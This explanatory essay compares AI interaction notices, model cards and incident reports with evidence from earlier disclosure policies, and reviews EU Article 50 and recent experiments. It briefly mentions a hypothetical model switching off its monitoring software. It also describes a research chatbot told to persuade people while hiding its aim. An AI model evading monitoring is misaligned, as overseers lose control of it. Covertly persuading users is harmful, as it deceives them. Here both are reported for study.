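# When AI transparency should be aimed at users and when at regulators

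## Who receives AI disclosures and what they are meant to change

AI disclosure rules require companies and public bodies to disclose information about the AI systems they build or use. Some of this information goes to people while they are using a system, some is published, and some goes only to government. Legislators in the United States and Europe have adopted all three kinds of rules in recent years, usually under the heading of transparency, although the readers have different powers.

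Suppose a company learns that its medical chatbot gets one drug dose in two hundred wrong. If it displays that figure above the chat window, a patient might check the dose with a pharmacist, or might not know what to make of the figure and carry on. If it publishes the figure in a technical document, a hospital could use it to choose between products, and the company might fix the fault before publication because it expects hospitals and newspapers to look. If it sends the figure in confidence to a health regulator, officials could compare it with reports from a dozen other companies and discover that all of them rely on the same faulty drug database, which no patient could have found out. But the regulator might take a year to discover this, which is too late to warn a patient who is about to take a dose.

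A discloser is the company or body that a rule requires to give information. A user is a person who uses or talks to an AI system, as distinct from a business that builds on it. An overseer is a public body, usually a regulator, that receives information to supervise, investigate or make rules. Intermediaries are the journalists, researchers, auditors, professional buyers and rating groups who read disclosures on other people's behalf.

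Most AI disclosure takes one of three forms. An AI interaction notice tells people they are dealing with an AI system, as in a banner reading "You are chatting with an AI assistant". Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires such notices. A model card is a published description of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. The card for a speech-recognition model might give error rates for several accents and warn against using the model to transcribe court hearings. AI labs call their long versions system cards. An incident report describes a particular failure or harm, and the discloser publishes it or sends it to an overseer. For example, a developer might report to a state agency that one of its models switched off the software monitoring it. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report the most serious incidents. An incident report is confidential if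 the overseer may read it but the public may not.

| Instrument | Who receives it | When | What that reader could do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interaction notice | The user | At the start of a conversation | Ask for a human, keep private details back, check the answers, leave |
| Model card | Anyone, including intermediaries and business customers | Usually when the developer releases the model | Compare models, test the developer's figures, buy elsewhere, publicise a gap |
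| Confidential incident report | An overseer | After something has gone wrong | Look for a pattern across companies, investigate, issue a warning, write a rule |

### The disclosure cycle

Governments have used disclosure in fields other than AI for a century. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compares eighteen of these policies, fifteen American and three international, ranging from stock-market filings to colour-coded terrorism alerts. It calls them "targeted transparency" policies. A government makes an organisation publish specific, standardised facts to reduce a particular risk or improve a particular service, but leaves everyone free to decide whether and how to act on those facts.

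A disclosure changes something only if every step in a chain of events happens. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) divides the chain into six steps, which restaurant grades in Los Angeles County illustrate. The county makes a rule (step one), and since 1998 restaurants have had to display a card in the window with an A, B or C from their latest hygiene inspection (step two). A passer-by sees a C and weighs it against the menu and the price (step three), then walks on to the next restaurant (step four). The owner notices that sales have fallen and connects this with the card (step five), then cleans the kitchen (step six). The next inspection produces a new grade, and the cycle starts again.

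The process stops if any step fails, and most failures happen early, because people make everyday decisions by habit and will not spend much effort on a new fact. Fung and colleagues found that people use information in their decisions when it helps them get something they already want, when it is available in a usable format at the time and place of the decision, and when they can understand it. The window card does well on all three. The safety sheets that American employers must provide for hazardous chemicals do badly. Workers in one study understood only about 60 percent of their contents, and a worker who did understand could seldom change jobs or persuade a manager to switch chemicals.

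The discloser's response to users' choices can fail in the same ways. A carmaker with a three- or four-year design cycle cannot respond quickly to a drop in sales of cars prone to rolling over. A food company may blame a rival's advertising for falling sales of a sugary cereal.

A chatbot banner appears at the right time and place, and anybody can understand it, but its value depends on whether the user has alternatives. Fung and colleagues remark that a hygiene grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant. Similarly, a banner does little for a customer whose bank handles complaints only by chatbot. The later steps, in which the company notices what users do and responds, are even less reliable. A user who reads the banner and decides not to mention an illness has acted on it, but the company sees nothing it could respond to.

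The cycle also distinguishes between a policy's effects and its effectiveness. A policy has effects if people behave differently because of it, but it is effective only if that change serves the policy's purpose. Shoppers who use a nutrition label to pick biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat have responded to the label, but their choice does nothing to reduce heart disease, which was Congress's aim for the labels. Similarly, if people in an experiment stop using a chatbot after learning that it is one, the disclosure has had an effect. Whether it was effective depends on what its drafters wanted, and if the chatbot was giving good advice, the users may be worse off.

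### Which policies worked

Fung and colleagues could rate only eight of the eighteen policies, all of them American, because there was too little research on the others. The last column below is based on their account of who used the information.

| Policy | Rating | Who acted on the information |
|---|---|---|
| Company finances | Highly effective | Investors, with help from analysts and brokers |
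| Los Angeles restaurant grades | Highly effective | Diners |
| Mortgage lending by race, sex and income | Highly effective | Community groups and bank regulators |
| Nutrition labels | Moderately effective | Some shoppers, mostly educated and health-conscious |
| Factories' toxic releases | Moderately effective | Congress, environmental regulators, the companies themselves |
| Workplace chemicals | Moderately effective | Employers buying chemicals, more than workers |
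| Death rates in heart surgery (New York, Pennsylvania) | Ineffective | Few patients; some New York hospitals |
| Plant closings | Ineffective | Few workers |

In the failed cases, the people who received the information could do little with it. Workers given sixty days' notice of a closing were still working during that time, and the notice created no new jobs. Heart patients tend to choose a surgeon under pressure, within the limits of an insurance plan and on a doctor's advice, and 87 percent of cardiologists in one Pennsylvania survey said published death rates had little or no influence on their referrals. New York's system is harder to judge than its rating suggests, because death rates fell in the first years of publication even though patients did not seem to use the figures and better hospitals did not gain market share. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that the system may deserve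 a rating of "moderately effective".

Mortgage disclosure worked for a different reason. Community groups and regulators read the tables of a bank's loans by race and income, which hardly any borrower needs to do. Community groups built public cases against particular banks and negotiated with them. Regulators read the tables because federal law made a bank's record of serving its community a factor in approving mergers, and banks tended to improve their lending before they applied to merge.

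These ratings are only informed judgements. Fung and colleagues picked mature policies that other researchers had already studied, without random sampling or a formal meta-analysis, and they wrote nearly twenty years ago. One of the three top ratings has since been seriously challenged. It relied on a 2003 study by the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, which credited the Los Angeles grades with a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that the result does not hold with better data and methods. In the working-paper version, they explain that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit Southern California in the years before grading began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards, and that it fell just as sharply in neighbouring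 counties that had not changed their grading. Jin and Leslie (2019), replying under the same title, stand by their conclusion when Los Angeles is compared with the rest of California, but concede that the difference is insignificant when it is compared with the rest of Southern California.

That concession matters because the neighbouring counties are the natural comparison. There is still evidence that diners and owners noticed the cards. Revenue rose 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and fell 1 percent at those with a C. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 to 83 percent by 2003, but the Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil run, acknowledges signs that inspectors grew more lenient, which may explain part of the rise. The grades had effects, but "highly effective" is now too strong, even for the purest example of ordinary people changing an industry by reading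 a notice.

### Three routes from disclosure to change

In four of the eight cases, the people who made the most use of the information were not the people at risk. It therefore helps to separate three ways a disclosure can change behaviour, since each needs different evidence.

Most people expect disclosure to work through individual choice, when someone reads it and decides differently. This can help that person even if the discloser changes nothing, just as a diner who avoids a dirty kitchen is safer whether or not the owner cleans it. If enough people choose differently, the discloser also has a reason to change. AI interaction notices depend almost entirely on individual choice.

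Disclosers can change their own behavior before any reader has acted. When Congress required factories to publish their toxic releases, executives of some large companies promised cuts of up to 90 percent before the first figures came out. Food companies launched healthier product lines before labels became compulsory. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, report that water agencies required to disclose contaminants also acted in anticipation. Managers in these cases were guessing at how the public would react, and for toxic releases, researchers found little lasting response from home buyers or local residents. Disclosure can also work inside a company. Some companies had never collected the figures until they had to publish them, and a safety manager who has lost an internal argument can reopen it by pointing to the coming disclosure. The main hope for model cards,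 whose typical reader is a specialist, is that they will change developers' own behavior in this way.

The weakness of this approach is that firms can improve the reported figures without reducing the harm. Reported toxic releases fell by about half in ten years, but part of the drop came from new estimating methods and part from switching to chemicals that were not necessarily less toxic.

The remaining route is action by an overseer. An official learns from many reports what no single discloser or customer could see, then investigates, warns or makes a rule. Bank regulators did this with mortgage data. Environmental regulators had wanted stricter controls on toxic chemicals for over a decade but lacked reliable figures to support them until factories had to report.

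The data in both examples were public, as the definition of targeted transparency requires, so a confidential incident report doesn't qualify. Customers can't react to a report they never see, so the pressure that drives steps three to five of the cycle has to come from the overseer's own powers. If the overseer does nothing, no one else will notice. The history is discouraging. According to Fung and colleagues, American officials before the 1980s gathered huge amounts of information about risks from companies, but most of it "made a one-way trip to Washington or state capitals" and stayed in the files.

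In some settings, a disclosure rule will not work whichever audience it is aimed at. Weil and colleagues advise governments to look for another tool when experts have not agreed on how to measure the risk, when nobody can explain it clearly, or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to run the system. They suggest a ban where some people would still face an unacceptable hazard whatever the label said, as with mercury in food.

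### Disclosure owed as a right

A government can also require disclosure because someone is entitled to the information, whatever they do with it. The US Freedom of Information Act of 1966 gives any person a right to federal records, with exceptions for matters like national security and privacy. Fifteen years after Congress passed it, auditors found that 82 percent of requests came from businesses, 9 percent from the press and 1 percent from individuals and public interest groups. The law did a poor job of informing ordinary citizens, but that doesn't mean they have no claim to see the records.

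People plausibly have the same kind of claim to know whether they are talking to a machine. If a man spends an evening confiding in what he takes to be a helpline volunteer and later learns that it was software, he has a complaint against the operator, even if the advice was good and he would have said the same things anyway. The operator let him believe something false about whom he was confiding in. His complaint would stand even if an experiment showed that notices leave behaviour unchanged. It also stands against the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider's general case against mandated disclosure, insofar as that case rests on disclosure's failure to improve decisions.

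The right is met only if the person finds out, so a sentence on the ninth page of the terms of service does not satisfy it. It covers a single fact that takes a few words to convey. It would have to be stretched a good deal to cover two hundred pages of test results, so the argument for model cards has to rest mostly on what they change. The argument for confidential incident reports rests entirely on what they change, since the public never receives them.

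One law can have both justifications. Congress adopted toxic-release reporting as a right-to-know measure. Fung, Graham and Weil recount in *Eighteen Major Cases*, the appendix to their book, that the Environmental Protection Agency at first regarded it as burdensome paperwork. Once companies began cutting their releases, federal officials praised it as one of the country's most successful environmental regulations. They would have had no reason to praise it if pollution hadn't fallen, but people living near the factories would still have had the same claim to know what was being released.

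## When a notice changes what an individual does

A notice changes what someone does only if they see it, read it and understand it. It must also bear on a choice they can still make, and they must prefer an available alternative once they know the fact. People drop out at each of these points, and the losses compound.

In an invented example, a travel insurer adds a line to its checkout page saying that the policy excludes illnesses the customer already has, and 10,000 customers reach the page.

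| Step | Share who get through | Customers left |
|---|---|---|
| Read the line | 60% | 6,000 |
| Understand that it covers, say, their asthma | 50% | 3,000 |
| Could get a policy that suits them better | 20% | 600 |
| Switch to that policy | 50% | 300 |

None of these rates is especially bad, but only 3 percent of customers end up with a different policy (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03). If the insurer rewrote the line so that everybody read and understood it, 1,000 people would switch. If rival insurers offered suitable cover to everyone, 1,500 people would switch even with the original wording.

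A low switching rate doesn't prove that the notice failed. Most of the 3,000 customers who understood it had no better option, so they were right to stay. A researcher who counts only the customers who switched can't tell whether the rest ignored the notice or understood it and had good reason to stay.

### How many people read

Hardly anyone reads a long document that they have to click to open. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. One or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the end-user licence, the contract that sets out what a buyer may do with the software and what the seller owes if it fails. Most of those who opened it read only a small part.

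The working-paper version, Bakos and colleagues (2009), used a smaller set of companies, all of which let shoppers see the licence before buying but did not make them click through it. In January 2007 the panel made 120,545 visits to software retailers and opened a licence in 55 of them. The median time on the licence page was 29 seconds, but the average licence was 2,277 words long, which takes eight to ten minutes to read.

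Bakos and colleagues were testing the argument that an "informed minority" of buyers can protect those who never read the terms. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde had proposed in 1979 that if some buyers compare contract terms and the seller can't tell who they are, the seller will offer everyone decent terms to avoid losing them. In Schwartz and Wilde's illustration, the minority had to be 20 to 30 percent of buyers, about a hundred times the share that Bakos and colleagues found.

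Bakos and colleagues estimated that a year of maintenance and support costs a software company about 20 percent of the product's price. Suppose a company sells 100,000 copies at $50. Including support in every licence would cost it $1 million. If two in every 1,000 buyers are informed, and all of them refuse to buy without support, the company loses 200 sales worth $10,000, so it will leave support out.

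Not reading a licence can be a reasonable decision. Shoppers opened licences more often when the company was small or was giving its software away, so they seem to have relied on reputation where they could. Other studies have found higher figures, and a review by the UK's Behavioural Insights Team cites estimates that from under 1 percent to roughly 20 percent of people open terms and privacy policies.

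Making the document easier to find doesn't help much. Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, also used browsing records of software shoppers, and found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. The few who did read it were just as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided. They may not have understood the terms, cared about them, or expected a rival's to be better.

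In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) found that two ways of simplifying privacy notices did little to inform people or make them more careful. They compared ordinary notices with versions that followed recommended practice for clear presentation, and with warning boxes listing the least expected uses of personal data. The warning boxes tested an idea from *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, which proposes a standard box containing only the terms that are worse than buyers expect, with the most important first.

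Omri Ben-Shahar was already a well-known critic of disclosure. According to University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, he and Adam Chilton worried that readers would distrust a result that matched their own views, so they circulated a draft of the paper before collecting the data. The precaution makes the finding more credible, but the finding is about privacy, where the possible harm is distant and hard to picture, and where refusing often means going without the service. In testimony to Congress, Ben-Shahar (2017) went further and said his research showed that simplified privacy disclosures "will have no effect" on consumers or on the companies collecting their data, which is a broader claim than one experiment can support.

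### Notices at the moment of choice

Calorie labels are a much easier test, because the label is a single number, diners see it while ordering, and the lighter dish is on the same menu. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies for Cochrane, which pools medical and public-health evidence. Sixteen randomised studies, with 9,850 participants, measured what people selected. People who saw labels chose 1.8 percent fewer calories, or 11 fewer for a typical 600-calorie meal.

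Clarke and colleagues rate this result as high-certainty, and it hardly changed when they dropped the weaker studies. They also estimate that people ate 35 fewer calories out of 600, but they have little confidence in that figure because most of the studies behind it were short and done in laboratories. The evidence comes from rich countries, mostly from better-off people. Clarke and colleagues did not look at whether labels lead food companies to change their recipes.

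An average reduction of 11 calories can hide very different responses. The average would be the same if 19 diners in 20 ignored the label and the twentieth ordered a dish with 220 fewer calories. The label would have made a real difference to that one diner. For a health department, the effect per meal is small but may be worth having across a whole population, since a label costs little and applies to every meal sold.

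Payday lending let researchers test which facts change what borrowers do. A payday loan is a small cash advance repaid out of the borrower's next pay cheque, usually for a fee of $15 to $17 per $100 borrowed. Lenders in the United States already had to disclose the annual percentage rate (APR), which is usually well over 400 percent. The APR didn't mean much to borrowers, many of whom confused it with the fee and thought it was 15 percent.

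Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, persuaded a large lender to change the envelopes in which it handed over the cash. For two weeks, 77 stores in eleven states used a different envelope on different days, in a random order. On some days it was the lender's ordinary one. On others it carried one of three messages:

- The APR message set the typical payday rate of 443 percent beside the rates on credit cards, car loans and subprime mortgages.
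- The dollar message showed what it costs to owe $300. On a payday loan the fees come to $45 after two weeks and $270 after three months. On a credit card the interest is $2.50 and $15.
- The refinancing message showed how many times people typically renew a payday loan before they pay it off.

The lender then supplied about four months of later transactions for borrowers who had agreed to take part. The dollar message made people 5.9 percentage points (11 percent) less likely than the control group to borrow in a later pay cycle. All three messages reduced the average amount borrowed per pay cycle, by $55 with the dollar message, $38 with the APR message and $28 with the refinancing message. Some borrowers also got a savings planner with a fridge magnet, which had no effect.

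Borrowers could have worked out the dollar figures from the price list on the store wall. The envelope showed them the totals, for a period longer than the two weeks they tend to think about. It also reached people who would soon face the same decision again. Borrowers without a college education responded more strongly than graduates, whereas the shoppers who use nutrition labels are mostly educated.

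A lack of better options still limited what borrowers could do with the information. Many payday borrowers cannot get a credit card, and Bertrand and Morse did not expect the comparison to send people to cheaper lenders. Most borrowers could, however, borrow less or stop renewing. Most of the borrowing continued, and in the abstract of the published version Bertrand and Morse say they remain agnostic about whether better disclosure is enough to "remedy" payday borrowing.

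### A disclosure and a limit in the same law

The US Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act of 2009 (CARD Act) combined a notice to customers with direct limits on what banks could charge. Monthly statements had to show how long a customer making only the minimum payment would take to clear the balance and what that would cost, alongside the monthly payment that would clear it in 36 months. The Act also cut late fees and barred banks from charging a fee for exceeding the credit limit unless the customer had agreed to such fees.

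In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues measured both parts using records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks. They compared consumer cards, which the law covered, with small-business cards, which it did not. The two kinds of account had moved in parallel before the law, so the rules probably caused any gap that opened when they took effect.

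| | Repayment notice | Fee limits |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Accounts paying at about the 36-month rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3% | Fees fell by 1.6% of the amount borrowed |
| Saving to cardholders | At most $57 million a year | $11.9 billion a year |

The fee limits saved at least 200 times as much as the notice. The $57 million is a high estimate of the notice's savings, because it is calculated as if everyone who moved to the 36-month payment had been paying nothing before. Some may have been paying more than the 36-month amount. Agarwal and colleagues could not detect any change in total repayments.

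The fee limits lowered charges without requiring customers to be more careful. People paid late about as often as before, but the usual fee fell from around $40 to $25, though banks could charge $35 for repeated lateness. Banks still let customers exceed their credit limits but mostly stopped charging for it. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks raised interest rates to make up the lost fees, though their data cannot rule out that banks recovered up to 61 percent of the loss this way.

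The law's notice and its fee limits addressed different costs, so comparing their savings is not a direct test of a notice against a rule. The notice also appeared on the monthly statement, which people who bank online rarely open, and nobody knows how many customers saw it. But even if only a tenth of them did, and the rest would have responded in the same way, showing it to everyone would have saved at most $570 million, less than a twentieth of what the fee limits saved.

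### The dispute over restaurant grades

The hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows are much easier to notice than the credit-card notice, but researchers disagree about whether the grades made anyone healthier.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, the working version of their 2003 study, Jin and Leslie combined three sets of records from 1996 to 1998: every restaurant inspection in the county, the quarterly revenue of 13,544 restaurants from confidential tax data, and hospital admissions across California. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in about 5 percent more than those with a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5 percent.

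Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Jin and Leslie took the fall in hospital admissions as evidence that kitchens had become cleaner, but the later reanalysis undermines that evidence. It doesn't challenge the findings on scores and revenue, but without the fall in illness there is much less reason to think that the scores reflect cleaner kitchens.

In that reanalysis, Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's statistical model to southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading, treating those counties as if they had introduced the cards in 1998. They found an "effect" of about the same size. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had no restaurant grades, and its salmonella rate fell by 41 percent that year, compared with 20 percent in Los Angeles. The outbreak behind these figures seems to have come largely from one egg ranch, and egg producers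 had responded by testing and vaccinating their hens.

In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie suggest that the effects of the Los Angeles grades may have spilled over into the rest of Southern California. Some spillover is plausible, for instance if a restaurant chain cleaned up all its branches. But illness fell about twice as fast in a county without grades as in Los Angeles County, and the eggs are a simpler explanation for that than spillover.

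By then the finding had spread widely. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world had adopted restaurant grades since 2003, and Ho and colleagues found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61 percent of the debates they identified.

Grades can also lose their meaning once money depends on them. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions. He found grade inflation in San Diego, and in New York he found that inspectors differed so much that the grades were unreliable. Diners learn nothing from an A if every restaurant has one, and they may avoid a clean kitchen because of a B that another inspector would have marked as an A.

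People respond to hygiene information when it reaches them at the right moment. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project that put San Francisco's hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. Purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12 percent relative to the others, and an alert shown only for the worst restaurants reduced them by a further 9 percent. Restaurants that had received an alert were less likely to receive a second one. The purchase figures reflect intentions shown on a website, and the project did not measure illness.

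### When disclosure makes advice worse

A notice can also leave people worse off than no notice would. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), an experiment on conflicts of interest. Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance, and each got advice from someone who had examined it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high, and some of the participants they advised knew this.

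Guessers who knew that their adviser gained from high guesses discounted the advice, but not by enough. The advisers inflated their figures more when the conflict was disclosed than when it was hidden. As a result, disclosure made the guesses less accurate, lowered the guessers' earnings and raised the advisers' earnings.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice has a reason to exaggerate to compensate, and an adviser whose conflict is known may feel free to exaggerate because the listener has been warned. The listener learns the direction of the bias but not its size. Someone who knows that a broker earns commission on a fund still can't tell whether the fund is slightly worse than the alternatives or much worse.

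The experiment involved strangers, small sums and no lasting relationship. A financial adviser who wants clients to come back has more to lose by exaggerating. But the experiment shows that both the discloser and the reader may react to a notice. A study that measures only whether people read and understood the notice would not detect the discloser's reaction.

### The case against mandated disclosure, and the reply

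Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that failures like these are normal, and that lawmakers should stop requiring disclosure by default when people face an unfamiliar and complicated choice. They say most people don't want to make many of the decisions that disclosure leaves to them, and prefer to rely on habit or on someone they trust. Those who do want to decide often lack the background to use what they are told. For instance, a warning about a mortgage's early-repayment penalty helps only a borrower who can estimate how likely they are to move house.

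They also argue that a complete notice is too long to read, while a short one leaves out things that matter to somebody. Even short notices pile up, because each legislature and agency adds its own without considering the others. At the length Bakos and colleagues measured, reading one software licence a week would take seven to nine hours a year, not counting privacy policies, loan agreements and medical consent forms.

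Their last objection is political. Disclosure costs a government almost nothing and offends few people, so legislators can adopt it in place of a rule that would work. If Congress had settled for the repayment notice in the CARD Act, it could have said it had acted on credit-card costs, but cardholders would have gone without $11.9 billion a year in savings.

Defenders of disclosure accept much of this. In *Targeted Transparency as Regulation*, Kwoka and Dupey describe the research on disclosure's results as mixed or outright negative, and note that even its supporters often qualify their support. Defenders reply that the failures have identifiable causes. In *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) argue that disclosure works only when the information becomes "embedded" in the everyday decisions of both the people who use it and the organisations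 that disclose it. On this view, a simple, comparable fact can succeed where a forty-page contract fails, if people see it when they are choosing. Fung, Graham and Weil open *What Makes Transparency Work?*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure*, with the Los Angeles restaurant grades as their model.

Defenders of simple notices can no longer cite the fall in illness as evidence, but they can cite the trials of envelopes and calorie labels, which were randomised, unlike the restaurant study. These trials are hard to reconcile with the view that simple notices do nothing. But the gains were modest, which supports Ben-Shahar and Schneider's political argument, because a notice that changes 2 or 10 percent of behaviour is a poor substitute for a rule that could have protected everyone.

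The trials don't answer the objection about notices piling up, because each one added a single new message to whatever people already saw and measured the response over a few weeks or months. If every lender, shop and website printed a well-designed warning, each might have less effect than it did in a trial.

### Conditions for a notice to work

The notices that changed what people did reached them as they made a decision, or shortly before they faced the same decision again. Diners saw the calories as they ordered, and payday borrowers took the envelope home with a loan due within weeks. The repayment notice on credit-card statements was about a decision people make every month, but many of them never opened the statements.

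The successful notices also gave people a fact they could use without further knowledge. Payday borrowers already had the APR, which is more precise for comparing loans of different lengths, but the dollar figure worked better because they could compare it with their pay. The fact has to be new as well, because a label that confirms what a diner already assumed about a salad gives them no reason to order something else.

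In each case people could easily act on their own, by ordering another dish or borrowing less. But a household that reads about a contaminant in its drinking-water report may have no other supplier to switch to, however clear the report is.

The measure also has to stay accurate. Calorie counts and loan fees are fairly easy to check. But a hygiene grade depends on an inspector's judgement, and how much a disclosed conflict of interest matters depends on how the adviser behaves afterwards, so disclosure itself can make either one misleading.

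Even with all of this in place, the effects in these studies were mostly between about 2 and 12 percent. Effects of that size can be worthwhile when the notice is cheap and the people who ignore it lose a few dollars or eat a few extra calories. They are much less reassuring when ignoring the notice is dangerous. If a warning above a medical chatbot persuaded one user in ten to check a dose with a pharmacist, the other nine would still take the chatbot's dose unchecked.

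## Telling people they are talking to an AI

An AI interaction notice is easy to understand, but whether it changes what people do depends first on whether they already knew they were talking to an AI. Most people who open a chatbot app know this, but someone who answers a phone call may not.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that put an AI system on the market must design it so that people learn it is an AI no later than when they start interacting with it. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must also add machine-readable marks to the output. Organisations must label any deepfakes they publish, as well as any AI-written text on matters of public interest that they publish without human review. Authorities can fine an offender up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever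 is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

The EU postponed some of the Act's main rules in July 2026 but left Article 50 almost intact. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the rules for many high-risk systems moved to December 2027. Within Article 50, the EU delayed only the requirement for machine-readable marks, and only for systems already on the market before 2 August. That grace period ended on 2 December.

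The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as a proper notice, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A banner reading "You are interacting with an AI system" is acceptable, but it is not enough to put a sentence in the terms and conditions, call the chatbot an "assistant", or state that "this system uses LLMs". One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, including AI companions, health and financial advice, and long conversations with people in emotional distress.

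AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, must disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. A company can leave out the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that they were dealing with an AI. *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes this exception as limited.

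Companies can choose the form of a chatbot notice. The voluntary code that the European Commission published in June, announced in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), covers marks and labels on content.

American states have passed narrower laws. Since 2019, California has banned using bots to deceive people online about their artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Two newer laws cover companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires a notice that the chatbot is not human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires such a notice if a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human. At least every three hours, operators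 must also remind users they know are minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

The European Commission says the chatbot notice should help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on AI and adjust how far they trust it. Experiments can test whether the notice does this.

### A label and an intent disclosure in the same trial

In the last week of July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that was trying to change their minds (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with the chatbot, and rated the policy again. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 60 policies on which an earlier experiment had found people relatively easy to persuade.

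The survey introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. It behaved the same way for everyone, but what participants saw around the chat window was randomized. One group saw an intent disclosure, a message telling people what an AI system has been instructed to achieve with them.

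| Group | What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | A plain chat window | 12.6 points |
| AI label | A card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, stating that they would be talking to an AI chatbot and not a person, then a banner throughout the chat | 13.1 points |
| AI label and intent disclosure | The same card, with the position the chatbot would argue for, its instructions, and the fact that these told it to hide its aim; the banner repeated that it was instructed to change their opinion | 6.3 points |

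The AI label made no meaningful difference to persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to establish this, because a nonsignificant result on an ordinary test could simply mean that the study was too small to detect a difference. Before collecting any data, they decided to call the two groups equivalent only if they could rule out an effect of 3.7 points or more in either direction. The data ruled out both an increase and a decrease of that size.

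After accounting for the issue each person discussed, they estimated a difference of 0.06 points between the two groups, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08, well inside the margin. (Equivalence testing uses a 90 percent interval because it involves two one-sided tests, each with a 5 percent error rate.) The label may have shifted opinions by a point or two, but it offered little protection against a chatbot that shifted them by more than 12.

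Of the participants shown the label, 97.8 percent remembered it afterwards, so they hadn't overlooked it. But people could tell they were talking to an AI without it, since 98 to 99 percent of every group, including the one shown no label, said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30 percent of the people shown no label even remembered seeing one.

Telling people they were talking to an AI might not have helped much even if they had been fooled. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an experiment by Esther Boissin and colleagues, in which conversations with an AI were about equally persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human. If that holds generally, knowing that the speaker is a machine does little to make a good argument less persuasive.

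The intent disclosure roughly halved the shift, and the estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 issues. People who saw it argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative. They also thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. They wrote slightly more messages than the group with no notice and did not give up on the conversation sooner.

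The disclosure combined several pieces of information, and the trial can't show which mattered. Learning that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim may have put people off more than learning that it had an aim. Disclosure might therefore have a smaller effect if a campaign gave no such instruction. The effect could fade once people have seen dozens of these cards. Participants also had to complete two rounds of chat, whereas in ordinary life some would have closed the window as soon as they read the card.

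A smaller shift in opinion isn't necessarily a better outcome, because the chatbot argued from evidence and the trial did not measure whether people ended up with more accurate beliefs. If a health department used an openly persuasive chatbot to correct false beliefs about a vaccine, the same disclosure might leave more people with those beliefs. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge this drawback for public bodies that want to inform people. Disclosing intent is easiest to defend on the grounds that people are owed it, because it lets them decide how much to discount what they hear. That depends on the operator describing its instructions truthfully, which users cannot check.

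### A disclosed interest that made no difference

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result from an investing experiment run in April and May 2026. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two providers of the same index fund. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units per purchase and 3 percent of the final value.

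Which provider was better depended on the amount invested and not on the market, which multiplied what was left after fees by the same amount for both. For someone investing 100 units each period, A left 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units of each purchase after fees, and B left 94 × 0.97 = 91.2. For someone investing 45, A left 39.1 and B left 37.8. Without advice, 64 percent of investors picked the better provider.

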